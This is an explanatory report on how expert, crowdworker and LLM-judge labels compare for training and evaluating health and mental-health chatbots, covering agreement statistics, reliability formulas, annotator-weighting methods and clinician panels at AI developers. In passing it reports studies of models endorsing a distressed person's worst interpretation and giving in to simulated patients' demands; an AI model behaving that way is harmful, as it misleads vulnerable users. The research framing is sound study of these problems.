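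If every pair has one right answer, all physicians are equally accurate, and everyone's errors are independent, the agreement rates imply that a single physician is right about 82 percent of the time, a user 66 to 72 percent, and the majority of three physicians 91 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because some disagreements aren't errors. But they suggest that having several physicians label each pair could improve the labels about as much as replacing a user with one physician.

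A developer who reuses general-purpose data can keep the prompts and responses and replace only the labels. Relabeling 3,000 pairs at the rate Lyu and colleagues paid would cost at most about $6,500, because that rate also covered the rubrics. More careful labeling would cost more.

Developers should also check whether "expert" in a dataset's name describes the voters or the prompts. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes arena-expert-5k, one of the sources that Lyu and colleagues used, as a subset of the public votes on Arena, filtered for sophisticated, specialized prompts. Some of the voters may well be professionals asking about their own work, but filtering by prompt doesn't establish who voted.

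### What users miss in emotional support

Researchers can sometimes identify what lay people overlook. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *When Support Escalates Distress* (later retitled *What Users Cannot See*), studied how language models respond to people who describe their troubles on Reddit. They distinguished three things a response can do. If someone writes that their sister ruined a family holiday on purpose, the response can soothe by acknowledging the hurt, reframe by suggesting another explanation, or endorse by agreeing that the sister meant to do it.

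Two clinically trained annotators coded 60 responses for these behaviors, and 94 American adults rated the same responses as part of a larger set. About three lay people rated each response. The table compares their majority view with the trained annotators' label in cases where both annotators agreed.

| Behavior | Lay raters noticed it when present | Lay raters correctly said it was absent |
|---|---|---|
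| Soothing | 86% | 59% |
| Reframing | 67% | 80% |
| Endorsing | 60% | 86% |

Lay raters often saw comfort where the trained annotators saw none, and they missed two in five of the 30 cases of endorsement. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 42 to 75 percent. The trained annotators also agreed least on endorsement out of the three labels.

Lay raters' preferences might do little to discourage a model from confirming a distressed person's worst interpretation. When the researchers told the model to respond as a friend, it endorsed the person's interpretation more and reframed it less than when they told it to respond as a therapist. The lay raters found the two versions about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4.

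The study doesn't test whether experts' preferences would do better. The trained annotators recorded what each response did, and the study doesn't report which response they would have chosen. Endorsement is sometimes right, for example when someone really has been treated unfairly. The study also didn't measure how the responses affected anyone's distress.

### Whose preferences AI judges share

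An LLM judge costs far less than a person, and developers often defend using one by reporting how often it agrees with humans. Jha tested three open-weight judges on samples of 2,500 MultiPref items, showing each pair of responses in both orders. All three agreed more with crowdworkers than with experts.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowdworkers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
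| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 |

These figures cover only the items on which a judge gave the same answer in both orders. With all items included, the differences shrink to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and two are no longer clearly distinguishable from zero. The order of the responses had a larger effect, reversing the judges' choices on 24 to 45 percent of items. The judges that were less sensitive to order also leaned less toward the crowd. Jha suggests that crowdworkers' preferences may have shaped the judge models during their own training, but had no way to check.

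An earlier experiment found a much larger gap. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compare pairs of answers to 25 questions in their own field. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64 percent of the time, with the psychologists 60 percent, and with lay users about 80 percent. The dietitians agreed with one another 75 percent of the time, and the psychologists 72 percent. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by only 4 percentage points.

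In the explanations that Szymanski and colleagues collected, one psychologist called a response harmful because it offered a probable diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4, which served as the judge, tended to miss problems like this. It also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, whereas the experts often preferred short answers that a worried client could take in. The study used a small sample of 25 questions per field, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

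In other experiments, however, AI judges did better than lay people. In the emotional-support study, two newer judges, Qwen 3.8 Max and Claude Sonnet 5, agreed with the trained annotators' average ratings better than lay people did (weighted kappas of 0.63 to 0.72, against 0.41 to 0.53). *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for 200 supportive conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more reliable than crowdworkers, and its median agreement with experts (0.60) was about the same as experts' agreement with one another.

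The type of question may explain the conflict. The judges in both empathy studies worked from written definitions of particular qualities, such as whether a response gives unsolicited advice. Kumar and colleagues note that crowdworkers tend not to read detailed guidelines, while a language model can take them into account in full. In MultiPref, the judges chose the better response overall, without an expert's written standard. If this explanation is right, a developer can make a judge rate responses more like an expert by having experts write down what they look for.

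### AI judges and clinicians in Rwanda

However, a written standard isn't always enough. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared five LLM judges with six Rwandan clinicians. The LLM judges received the same scoring guide as the clinicians, along with four examples of human scores. Both groups rated about 3,000 answers to 524 questions from community health workers. Five language models and a local clinician had answered each question. The guide used a scale of 1 to 5 for each of 11 criteria, including agreement with medical consensus, possible harm and understanding of the local context.

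The researchers counted a judge as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was very likely to be within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude 4.1 Opus did best, meeting this standard on four of the 11 criteria, and MedGemma, a medical model, met it on three. Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on eight criteria, and GPT-5 was too harsh on eight. Combining several judges into a jury raised the best result to only five criteria, even though the researchers chose the jury's weights to fit the clinicians' scores.

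None of the judges or juries matched the clinicians on demographic bias. Nearly all of the judges gave almost every answer a perfect score on that criterion, so a developer who relied on them would have missed the bias that the clinicians found in some answers.

Matching an average is also easier than judging individual answers correctly, for the same reason that MultiPref's rankings hid reversed pairs. On individual answers, the average kappa between a judge and a clinician was only 0.22, compared with 0.32 between two clinicians. The human scores used for comparison came from evaluators who had discussed their larger disagreements, and the researchers dropped the few cases that remained unresolved.

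The clinicians favored human-written answers more strongly than any judge favored answers from its own model family. They also cost $9.17 per answer, about 75 times as much as the most expensive judge. Williams and colleagues think juries might be good enough to screen out grossly unsuitable models, but that it is too early to phase out human experts. They used models from 2025 with a simple prompt, so a newer or better-instructed judge might do better.

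Results from other medical studies vary widely. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), the best AI judge agreed with physicians almost as well as a physician did (kappas of 0.694 and 0.709). In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), a panel of AI judges agreed almost perfectly with two physicians on whether a model gave in to a simulated patient's demands. But the panel never classified a response as avoiding the issue, while one physician did so in 5 percent of conversations and the other in 11 percent.

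A judge's agreement with experts can also vary widely by language. *HealMed* (2026) compared a judge with medical experts on 45 answers in each of three languages and found good agreement in Thai (0.77), less in Chinese (0.56) and almost none in Japanese (0.11). In *BanTMedQA* (2026), a judge scored GPT-5 Mini's answers to Bangla medical questions at 80 percent, while human raters scored them at 58 percent. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge checked against physicians in one language or on one task will work for another.

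Outside medicine, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) gave models the full guidelines for five expert-labeled datasets in finance and other fields, and found that the models still fell notably short of human experts. The models tested are now more than a year old.

### Estimating expertise during training

Training can give more weight to labels from more reliable annotators. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this without knowing in advance which annotators are reliable. The method needs only a record of who gave each label.

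They treat each label as a mixture of the right answer and a random guess. Suppose a task has $K$ possible labels, and the model currently gives label $y$ a probability of $p(y)$. If annotator $i$ has expertise $\beta_i$, between 0 and 1, the chance that this annotator gives label $y$ is

$$P_i(y) = \beta_i\,p(y) + \frac{1-\beta_i}{K}$$

Training adjusts the model and every $\beta_i$ together to make the observed labels as likely as possible. Differentiating $\log P_i(y)$ shows how this works. An annotator's estimated expertise rises when the model gives their label a probability above $1/K$, and falls when the probability is lower. Each label's effect on the model is then its usual effect multiplied by

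$$w = \frac{\beta_i\,p(y)}{\beta_i\,p(y) + (1-\beta_i)/K}$$

Suppose there are three possible labels, and the model assigns a probability of 0.2 to the one an annotator chose. That label has 84 percent of its usual effect if the annotator's expertise is 0.9, but only 6 percent if it is 0.1. An annotator therefore mostly can't correct the model unless their expertise is high.

The largest gain on real labels came in deciding whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks. With one label per comment, accuracy rose from 84.7 percent with ordinary training to 92.4 percent. For this test, the researchers selected the 150 workers who agreed most with the reference labels and the 150 who agreed least.

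The change was between −0.2 and +0.4 points on a set of Reddit comments that trained raters of similar quality had labeled by emotion. When raters are about equally reliable, there is no reason to trust one person's label over another's, so the method works much like ordinary training. A developer with a few well-qualified physicians is probably closer to this case.

There are also obstacles to using the method on preference pairs. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested it only on tasks with fixed labels, using models of up to 780 million parameters. Expertise is harder to estimate when there are only two possible labels, as in a preference pair without ties. In one simulated two-option task, the method estimated a reliable annotator's expertise at 0.28 when the true value was 0.9. Many public datasets also don't record who gave each label, which forced Jha to abandon one preference dataset.

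The method may also favor annotators who already agree with the model. In the same two-option task, two of the three simulated annotators gave the wrong answer 90 percent of the time. The largest model still reached 76 percent accuracy, compared with 26 percent under ordinary training, presumably because it already rated the right answers as more plausible. If a model also favors long, detailed answers, as the crowd does, the method could give less weight to a physician who disagrees.

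### Where expert time is best spent

These results can also support hiring fewer experts. On the MultiPref items where each group was unanimous, experts and crowdworkers gave the same label 76 percent of the time and named opposite winners on about one item in eleven. For most of those items, a cheaper crowdworker label would have been just as informative as an expert's. A developer with a fixed budget would do better to send experts the pairs on which they are likely to differ from crowdworkers.

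*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied the labeling of what tutors do in a session. Two experts had spent six months developing a codebook, a set of written rules for this labeling. The researchers had six language models use the earliest version of the codebook to label 6,595 remarks. Experts familiar with the task then labeled some of the remarks on which the models disagreed most and explained their labels, and a language model revised the codebook accordingly.

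With the revised codebook, language models matched the experts' consensus labels 64.9 percent of the time, compared with 57.8 percent for the original, which had taken six months. The revision took only a few more hours of expert time. Having experts answer general questions about the disagreements led to a smaller improvement, to 60.5 percent. Two automatic methods that used no expert input made the original codebook worse. As with Lyu and colleagues' principles, the experts' reasons were useful well beyond the cases they had looked at.

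This approach depends on the models disagreeing where they need help, but they can miss the same problem. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM judges could pick out medical answers that omit something important, so that clinicians would need to review only those. The judges did little better than chance. To catch 90 percent of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have to review at least 90 percent of all answers. Even when a judge and the clinicians both found an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on the reasons only 24.6 percent of the time.

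Disagreement among crowdworkers is also a weak guide to when experts should be consulted. The two crowdworkers agreed with each other in all of the roughly 265 clear reversals in MultiPref, so a developer who consulted experts only when crowdworkers disagreed would have missed every one. Choosing pairs from closely matched models wouldn't have helped much either, since experts and crowdworkers differed about as often when one model was much better as when the models were close.

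A developer can estimate how much such a shortcut misses by also sending experts a random sample of the pairs on which the cheaper annotators agree. If two experts agreed with each other on 300 of these pairs, then at MultiPref's rate they would choose the opposite winner from the cheaper annotators on about 28. The developer could then look for what those 28 pairs have in common and send more pairs like them to experts.

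## Reliability studies: how far experts agree with one another

An expert's label is less useful if another expert would choose the other response. In MultiPref, two experts judged each comparison and disagreed about half the time. The reason for the disagreement matters because hiring more experts can cancel out occasional mistakes, but it can't resolve differences in what experts want from a good answer. In that case, hiring more experts makes the average steadier, but the average may not suit anyone.

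### Measuring agreement

Suppose two psychiatrists each read 100 chatbot replies and flag ten as unsafe, and four of their flags fall on the same replies. They agree on 88 replies, the 4 that both flagged and the 84 that neither did. That looks impressive, but two people who each flagged ten replies at random would agree on 82 of them on average. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

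$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.88 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.33$$

If each psychiatrist had flagged half the replies, chance agreement would be 50 percent, and agreement on 88 percent of the replies would give a kappa of 0.76. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, and it can be used with larger panels and when some ratings are missing.

For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies:

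$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{replies}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{replies}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

Suppose one psychiatrist scores three replies 3, 4 and 5, and another scores them 1, 2 and 3. The variance is 1 between replies and 2 between raters, with no other error, so the ICC is 1/3. Yet the two would choose the same reply in every preference pair. A low ICC can therefore come from one rater being stricter, which doesn't change preference labels. It can also come from replies being about equally good, which leaves little real difference to detect.

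### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested whether psychiatrists agree on what makes a good mental health reply. Four language models wrote 360 replies to invented messages about problems such as self-harm, psychosis and addiction. After a 90-minute calibration session, three psychiatrists scored every reply on eight factors from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model wrote it.

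| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Mean score, A | Mean score, B | Mean score, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 0.22 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 0.37 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.41 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.43 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | 0.44 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
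| Relevance | 0.26 | 0.51 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.27 | 0.53 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.56 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every single-rater ICC was below 0.40, which is poor by a common guideline. In absolute terms, the psychiatrists' scores differed less than this suggests. Each score was typically about half a point from the average of the three, and the ICCs may be low partly because the replies were very similar.

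Experts disagreed most about replies where mistakes are most dangerous. The average deviation was 0.60 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts or reinforcing hallucinations and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Seven of the ten most disputed replies concerned suicide or self-harm. The 0.14-point gap between suicide and ADHD is small but unlikely to be due to chance (95 percent interval 0.02 to 0.26).

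Interviews after the scoring showed that the experts had different priorities. Expert A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed replies that avoided active harm even if they offered little else. Expert B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat. Expert C stressed cultural context and wanted the model to state outright that it was an AI and not a professional.

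These outlooks explain the scores on boundaries well. Expert C gave 92 percent of the replies a 2, including nearly all of those Expert A gave a 4. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the two hold incompatible views of what an AI should do. But the study's scoring guide was also ambiguous. A 2 meant that a reply had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis, while a 4 meant that it stated its role clearly and recommended professional care. A reply that recommended a doctor but never mentioned being an AI fits neither description. Scoring the disclaimer and the recommendation separately might have removed much of the measured gap, although the experts would still have disagreed about how much a disclaimer matters.

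The harm scores fit the account less well. Jafari and colleagues' published scoring guide defines a 5 as no foreseeable harm, so Expert C, who gave high scores on the two harm scales, apparently found the replies safer than the other two experts did. The researchers instead interpret the high scores as a sign that C saw the most danger, which would match C's strictness elsewhere.

Three raters are enough to show that qualified psychiatrists can disagree persistently after calibration, but not how common each outlook is. With only one person per outlook, the effect of the outlook can't be separated from that person's habits. The study's narrow margins of error don't help with this, since scoring more replies provides no information about other psychiatrists. No psychiatrist scored the same reply twice, so the study also can't show how consistent each one was. Jafari and colleagues call the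 result an existence proof and ask for replication with other panels.

### Other panels, from low agreement to high

A Japanese panel agreed about as poorly. Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, had 15 counseling experts rate 18 simulated sessions without any calibration exercise. The single-rater ICC was between 0.20 and 0.26 on four of the five scales. It was 0.03 on the fifth, which rated how well the counselor handled a client's reasons for not changing. The simulated clients rarely resisted change, so even more capable raters would have had almost nothing to judge on that scale. Test cases with more resistance might have improved agreement.

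Physicians choosing between answers to medical questions did better. The three who labeled each pair for Lyu and colleagues were unanimous on 55.2 percent of pairs, with an overall kappa of 0.47. (If they could only choose one answer or the other, that much agreement would normally give a kappa of no more than about 0.40, so they may also have been able to call a tie.)

Agreement was higher still in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, where ten physicians judged whether short answers to exam-style questions were correct. Without discussing or calibrating their judgments, pairs of physicians agreed on an average of 84 percent of answers, with a mean kappa of 0.61.

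The highest agreement came from a study of suicide risk, the subject that divided the American psychiatrists. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six trained clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety, with three clinicians rating each conversation. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, and all three clinicians agreed on 75 percent of ratings. When two clinicians disagreed, however, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", which occurred in about 1 in 21 of all pairwise comparisons. Under the rating form's rules, one serious fault was enough to put a conversation in the worst category, so two clinicians could give ratings at opposite ends of the scale if only one of them noticed an omission.

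All six clinicians worked for the company that developed the test, so they may have shared a standard that clinicians elsewhere would dispute.

### Facts and judgment

The same ten physicians in the German study also rated how difficult each question was. As one might expect, they agreed more on correctness, a matter of fact (Krippendorff's alpha 0.60), than on difficulty, a matter of judgment (0.21). However, the setup made it easier to agree on correctness, because the physicians had a reference answer and could abstain if a question was outside their expertise. For difficulty, they had to go by their own impression.

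Other results don't fit this distinction well. The American psychiatrists agreed less on whether a reply was correct (0.20) than on how well it showed listening (0.30). Bentley and colleagues' clinicians agreed more on safety than the German physicians did on correctness. These measures aren't strictly comparable, but the pattern suggests that having something specific to check matters more than this distinction. Bentley and colleagues used a form with 30 defined items, such as whether the chatbot asked a clear, direct question about suicidal thoughts.

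Missing information also divides experts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a response met a given criterion. Physicians disagreed in 28 percent of cases where the prompt was unclear or left out information that a question could have supplied, and in 13 percent where the prompt was clear. The rate was also 13 percent where the medicine itself was uncertain. One of the American psychiatrists described the same problem in picturing who would receive a reply, saying "I might imagine a different person than you do."

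In this larger dataset, most of the disagreement between physicians was specific to the case, which is evidence against the idea that experts disagree mainly because of their outlooks. Differences in physicians' overall leniency explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in judgments, the criteria explained 15.8 percent, and 81.8 percent was unexplained. A physician can be average overall and still hold unusual views on particular points, so the researchers also allowed each physician a separate standard for each criterion. This halved the share attributed to the criteria but did not reduce the unexplained share.

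Some of the disagreement may arise because individual physicians are inconsistent. None of them judged the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reread borderline breast biopsies matched their own earlier reading only 53 percent of the time. These panels all judged answers about physical or mental health, and lawyers or engineers might agree with one another more or less often than these panels did.

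### What more raters buy

If disagreement is random error, averaging reduces it. Let $V$ be the variance between replies and $E$ the variance of one rater's error, so that a single rating has reliability $\rho = V/(V+E)$. Averaging $n$ independent ratings leaves $V$ unchanged and cuts the error variance to $E/n$. The reliability of the average follows the Spearman-Brown formula:

$$\rho_n = \frac{V}{V + E/n} = \frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

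| Reliability of one rater | With three raters | With ten raters | Raters needed to reach 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 130 |
| 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 41 |
| 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 16 |
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 10 |

Kiuchi and colleagues report reliabilities of 0.79 to 0.84 for averaged ratings on their four better scales. The formula for the reliability of an average gives those values when all 15 experts are counted. But only eight to ten experts rated each session, and for nine the formula gives 0.69 to 0.76.

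So a panel whose members agree poorly can still produce a usable average if it collects enough ratings, but this can be expensive. Sixteen ratings for each of 3,000 responses would be 48,000 ratings, which would cost between $48,000 and $480,000 at $1 to $10 each, the range Lambert gives for a preference label.

The formula treats every departure from the average as error. If half of a profession wants one thing and half wants another, the average of a thousand ratings will be extremely reliable, meaning that another thousand professionals would produce nearly the same number. But that average may describe a standard none of them holds. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites a similar finding from another field, where Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that people continued to disagree about whether one sentence implies another as the number of ratings grew.

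### An average that neither expert would accept

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they have been thinking about suicide and don't want to talk to anyone they know. Two experts score three possible replies, and both would reject any that scores below 4. The scores are invented, but the two outlooks resemble those of Experts A and B.

| Reply | Safety-first expert | Engagement-first expert | Average |
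|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a crisis line at once and urges the person to call before saying more | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Asks what has happened, and brings up the crisis line once the person is talking | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Offers a sentence of sympathy, a crisis line and some general advice | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

A model trained to maximize the average will learn to give the third reply, which both experts would have rejected. The safety-first expert thinks it lacks urgency, and the engagement-first expert thinks the person will stop reading.

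If the two experts compare the replies in pairs instead, they split on all three pairs, so Bradley-Terry training gives the replies equal scores and the model learns nothing about which is better. If the developer adds a third expert and takes a majority vote, the third expert's outlook decides every pair.

Averaging works better when some reply satisfies both outlooks. A reply that gave the crisis line, asked directly about immediate danger and continued the conversation might get a 4 from each expert, which would give it the highest average score. But such a reply has to be among those the experts see.

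### From a small panel to many products

With few annotators, the model's outlook depends heavily on who is on the panel. Suppose 60 percent of a profession holds one outlook and 40 percent holds another. A random panel of three will have a majority from the smaller camp 35 percent of the time. If the developer takes majority votes, that camp will then decide every pair on which the two outlooks conflict. A panel of nine reduces the risk only to 27 percent. DPO can then amplify the panel's leaning.

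Reusing one panel's labels spreads that panel's outlook across products. If five developers each recruit their own panel of three, the chance that all five products follow the smaller camp of experts is about 0.5 percent, compared with 35 percent if they all reuse one panel's labels. With reused labels, a user who tries another product for a second opinion may get the same panel's opinion again.

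A developer who reuses the data usually can't see which outlook it reflects. Jafari and colleagues suggest giving more weight to experts whose outlook suits the setting, such as a crisis line, but this requires a record of who gave each label and what they believed. They also found that disagreement depended on which model wrote the replies. GPT-5's replies divided the psychiatrists most on boundaries, and Grok-4's divided them most on empathy. Reliability measured on an old model's replies may therefore not hold for a new model's.

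### Better rubrics and adjudication

The suicide-risk test shows how clearer rules and more training might improve agreement. In an early trial, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *VERA-MH Concept Paper*, had 15 clinicians rate simulated conversations and found their ratings inconsistent. The team then revised the rubric and planned more training. Clinicians in the later study practiced together and received feedback after every 30 conversations, and their alpha was 0.77. The size of the improvement is unknown because the raters and conversations had also changed and the early report gives no comparable figure.

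A clearer rubric can remove misunderstandings, and asking for missing details, such as the patient's age, can reduce guesswork. But when experts want different things, whoever writes the rubric has to choose between them. If a rubric requires every reply to state that it comes from an AI, raters will agree on whether a reply complies, but only because the rubric's writer has already sided with Expert C.

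Adjudication means settling disputed labels through discussion or a further opinion. The German researchers called in a tenth physician whenever the first two left an answer without a majority label, and the additional vote settled 92 percent of those answers. This is a practical way to get a label, but it doesn't show that the outvoted physician was wrong.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication would have helped their panel, but they didn't try it. They argue that long discussion can produce conformity, that one expert would have to give up a defensible clinical philosophy, and that there may be no correct answer to find. Discussion could still reveal that one expert had overlooked a sentence or pictured a different patient, and the HealthBench results suggest that such causes of disagreement are common. Researchers could test whether discussion helps by recording the experts' scores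 before and after it, along with their reasons for any change.

### Training that keeps the disagreement

A developer can also keep the split instead of resolving it. If a share $q$ of the experts prefer response A, a reward model can learn from that share directly:

$$\mathcal{L} = -q\log\sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1-q)\log\sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

The loss is lowest when the predicted chance of preferring A equals $q$. For a two-to-one split, that means a score gap of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Lyu and colleagues instead took the majority choice as the consensus, so the 45 percent of pairs on which their physicians disagreed counted the same as those on which they agreed.

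Evidence on whether keeping disagreement in the training labels helps is mixed, and it comes from ordinary text classification, not from preference training or medicine. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), researchers trained models to spot arguments with an unstated premise. Keeping the distribution of labels raised the share of these arguments that the model found from 61 to 71 percent. The researchers also changed the training objective, so they can't attribute the whole gain to keeping the disagreement.

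*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate speech, found that keeping the distribution of annotators' labels brought no significant gain on disputed posts. A model with a separate output for each annotator did worst on these posts, though it was less confident when it made mistakes near the line between hateful and merely offensive. The researchers point out that averaging the separate outputs at the end, as their method does, can hide the minority's view again.

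*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) proposes grouping annotators who tend to agree, because training a separate model for each person takes a lot of resources and many annotators supply too few labels. Grouping might suit a panel with two or three distinct outlooks, but with only three experts, each group could be a single person.

These methods preserve information about a dispute, but the chatbot still has to send one reply. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their outlook before labeling, and that developers treat strong disagreement as a reason for more cautious behavior or human review. Someone with clinical authority then has to decide which standard the product should follow, and revisit the decision as professional opinion changes. The suicide-risk test's developers expect to make such revisions themselves, and predict in *VERA-MH* (2026) that the rubric will change more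 than any other part of the test.

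## How AI developers use expert panels

The largest AI developers keep panels of clinicians and consult them again as models and policies change. Most public information about these panels comes from the companies themselves, and OpenAI has published the most, mainly about health.

### What panel members do

By October 2025, OpenAI had a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practiced in 60 countries. More than 170 of them worked on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. OpenAI reports in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that these clinicians wrote ideal responses, rated the safety of different models' responses, analyzed some responses in more depth and advised on the general approach. The company also writes guides that describe, for example, signs of psychosis and how the model should respond to them. Outside experts review these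 guides before OpenAI trains the model to follow them.

Some of the advice concerns questions that preference pairs cannot answer. OpenAI built a system that summarizes safety-related context from earlier in a conversation or from previous conversations for the model to use later. Psychiatrists and psychologists helped OpenAI decide when to create a summary, how much earlier context might matter and how long the model should consider it.

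The mental health work also shows how random samples can miss rare cases. OpenAI estimates that 0.01 percent of messages to ChatGPT contain possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 3,000 messages would probably include none. OpenAI therefore adds tests built from conversations in which it expects the model to do badly.

Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to serious situations and found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired responses from a new version of GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. An automatic test showed a larger improvement, scoring the new version as compliant with OpenAI's guides in 92 percent of difficult mental health conversations, compared with 27 percent for the previous GPT-5. The results don't conflict, because they compare the new version with different older models, but the clinicians' figure is better evidence of expert judgment.

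The clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether a response was desirable. Kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54 if half the responses were undesirable, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if a fifth were. OpenAI calls the agreement fair and uses the disagreements to see where professional opinion differs.

### Criteria that outlast a model

OpenAI's physicians also helped build HealthBench, the benchmark that Lyu and colleagues used to test their medical models. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians took part. The benchmark has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. Some conversations are synthetic, and others come from people trying to make a model fail.

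Each criterion is worth a number of points. *HealthBench*, a UK AI Security Institute guide to running the test, includes a conversation about starting insulin in which a response earns five points for explaining why the patient needs it. A language model checks which criteria a response meets, and the score is the points earned as a share of the maximum.

Adding up points can hide a dangerous omission. Suppose the criteria for a conversation about chest pain total 20 points, including five for telling the patient to call an ambulance. A response that omits this advice but meets every other criterion scores 75 percent. Geng and colleagues' rule avoids this problem by putting safety violations first.

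Developers can apply a criterion such as "explains why the patient needs insulin" to any future model's answers, so one round of physicians' work can test many models. But someone has to update the criteria when medical advice changes, and the test becomes less informative if developers train models on similar rubrics, as Lyu and colleagues did.

Outside experts mostly welcomed HealthBench. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Fierce Healthcare that grading against physicians' criteria was a very good method. He also said HealthBench focuses on situations outside health systems, so a hospital would need other tests as well.

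### 700,000 reviews and 3,000 pairs

In January 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a section of ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reports that more than 260 physicians had given feedback on model outputs over 600,000 times in two years, across 30 areas of focus. By June, a panel of physicians covering 49 languages and 26 medical specialties had reviewed more than 700,000 responses, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026).

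That is an average of about 2,700 reviews per physician, so the imagined developer's 3,000 pairs are roughly one physician's share of the work.

The extra labels might matter less than expected, because average quality improves so slowly as their number grows. The panel's breadth and its continuing work are probably more valuable. A cardiologist and a pediatrician can write about different emergencies, and physicians who review the current model can find mistakes that no earlier model made.

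A developer can't use these totals to work out how many labels a safe medical model needs, because OpenAI doesn't say how much of the feedback it uses for training. OpenAI says it turns physicians' feedback into rubrics and criteria that help researchers measure the model. In *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), it mentions "dedicated training" for health conversations but doesn't explain what that training involves.

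OpenAI also learned that people weren't using the product as planned. Users with access to the separate health section had more than 70 percent of their health conversations outside it. Someone looking for a recipe might want ChatGPT to remember a food allergy. In July, after physicians had tested the new version, OpenAI let users draw on their health information in any conversation. An old set of pairs, or a panel that reviewed only obvious medical questions, would have missed many of these cases.

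### Comparing physicians with models

OpenAI has repeatedly compared its models' answers with physicians' answers. In tests from September 2024, physicians could improve older models' answers by editing them, and the answers they wrote unaided scored lowest on HealthBench. By April 2025, unedited answers from two newer OpenAI models outscored the physicians, according to the technology news site The Decoder. OpenAI acknowledged that physicians don't normally write chat-style answers, so the comparison doesn't reflect how they care for patients.

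A harder test, HealthBench Professional, followed in 2026. It has 525 tasks from clinicians' work, such as consultations, documentation and research, and at least three physicians adjudicated each example. About a third come from physicians' deliberate attempts to expose weaknesses in models, and OpenAI included difficult conversations at 3.5 times their usual rate. The physicians whose answers OpenAI used for comparison had unlimited time and access to the web. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores:

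| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

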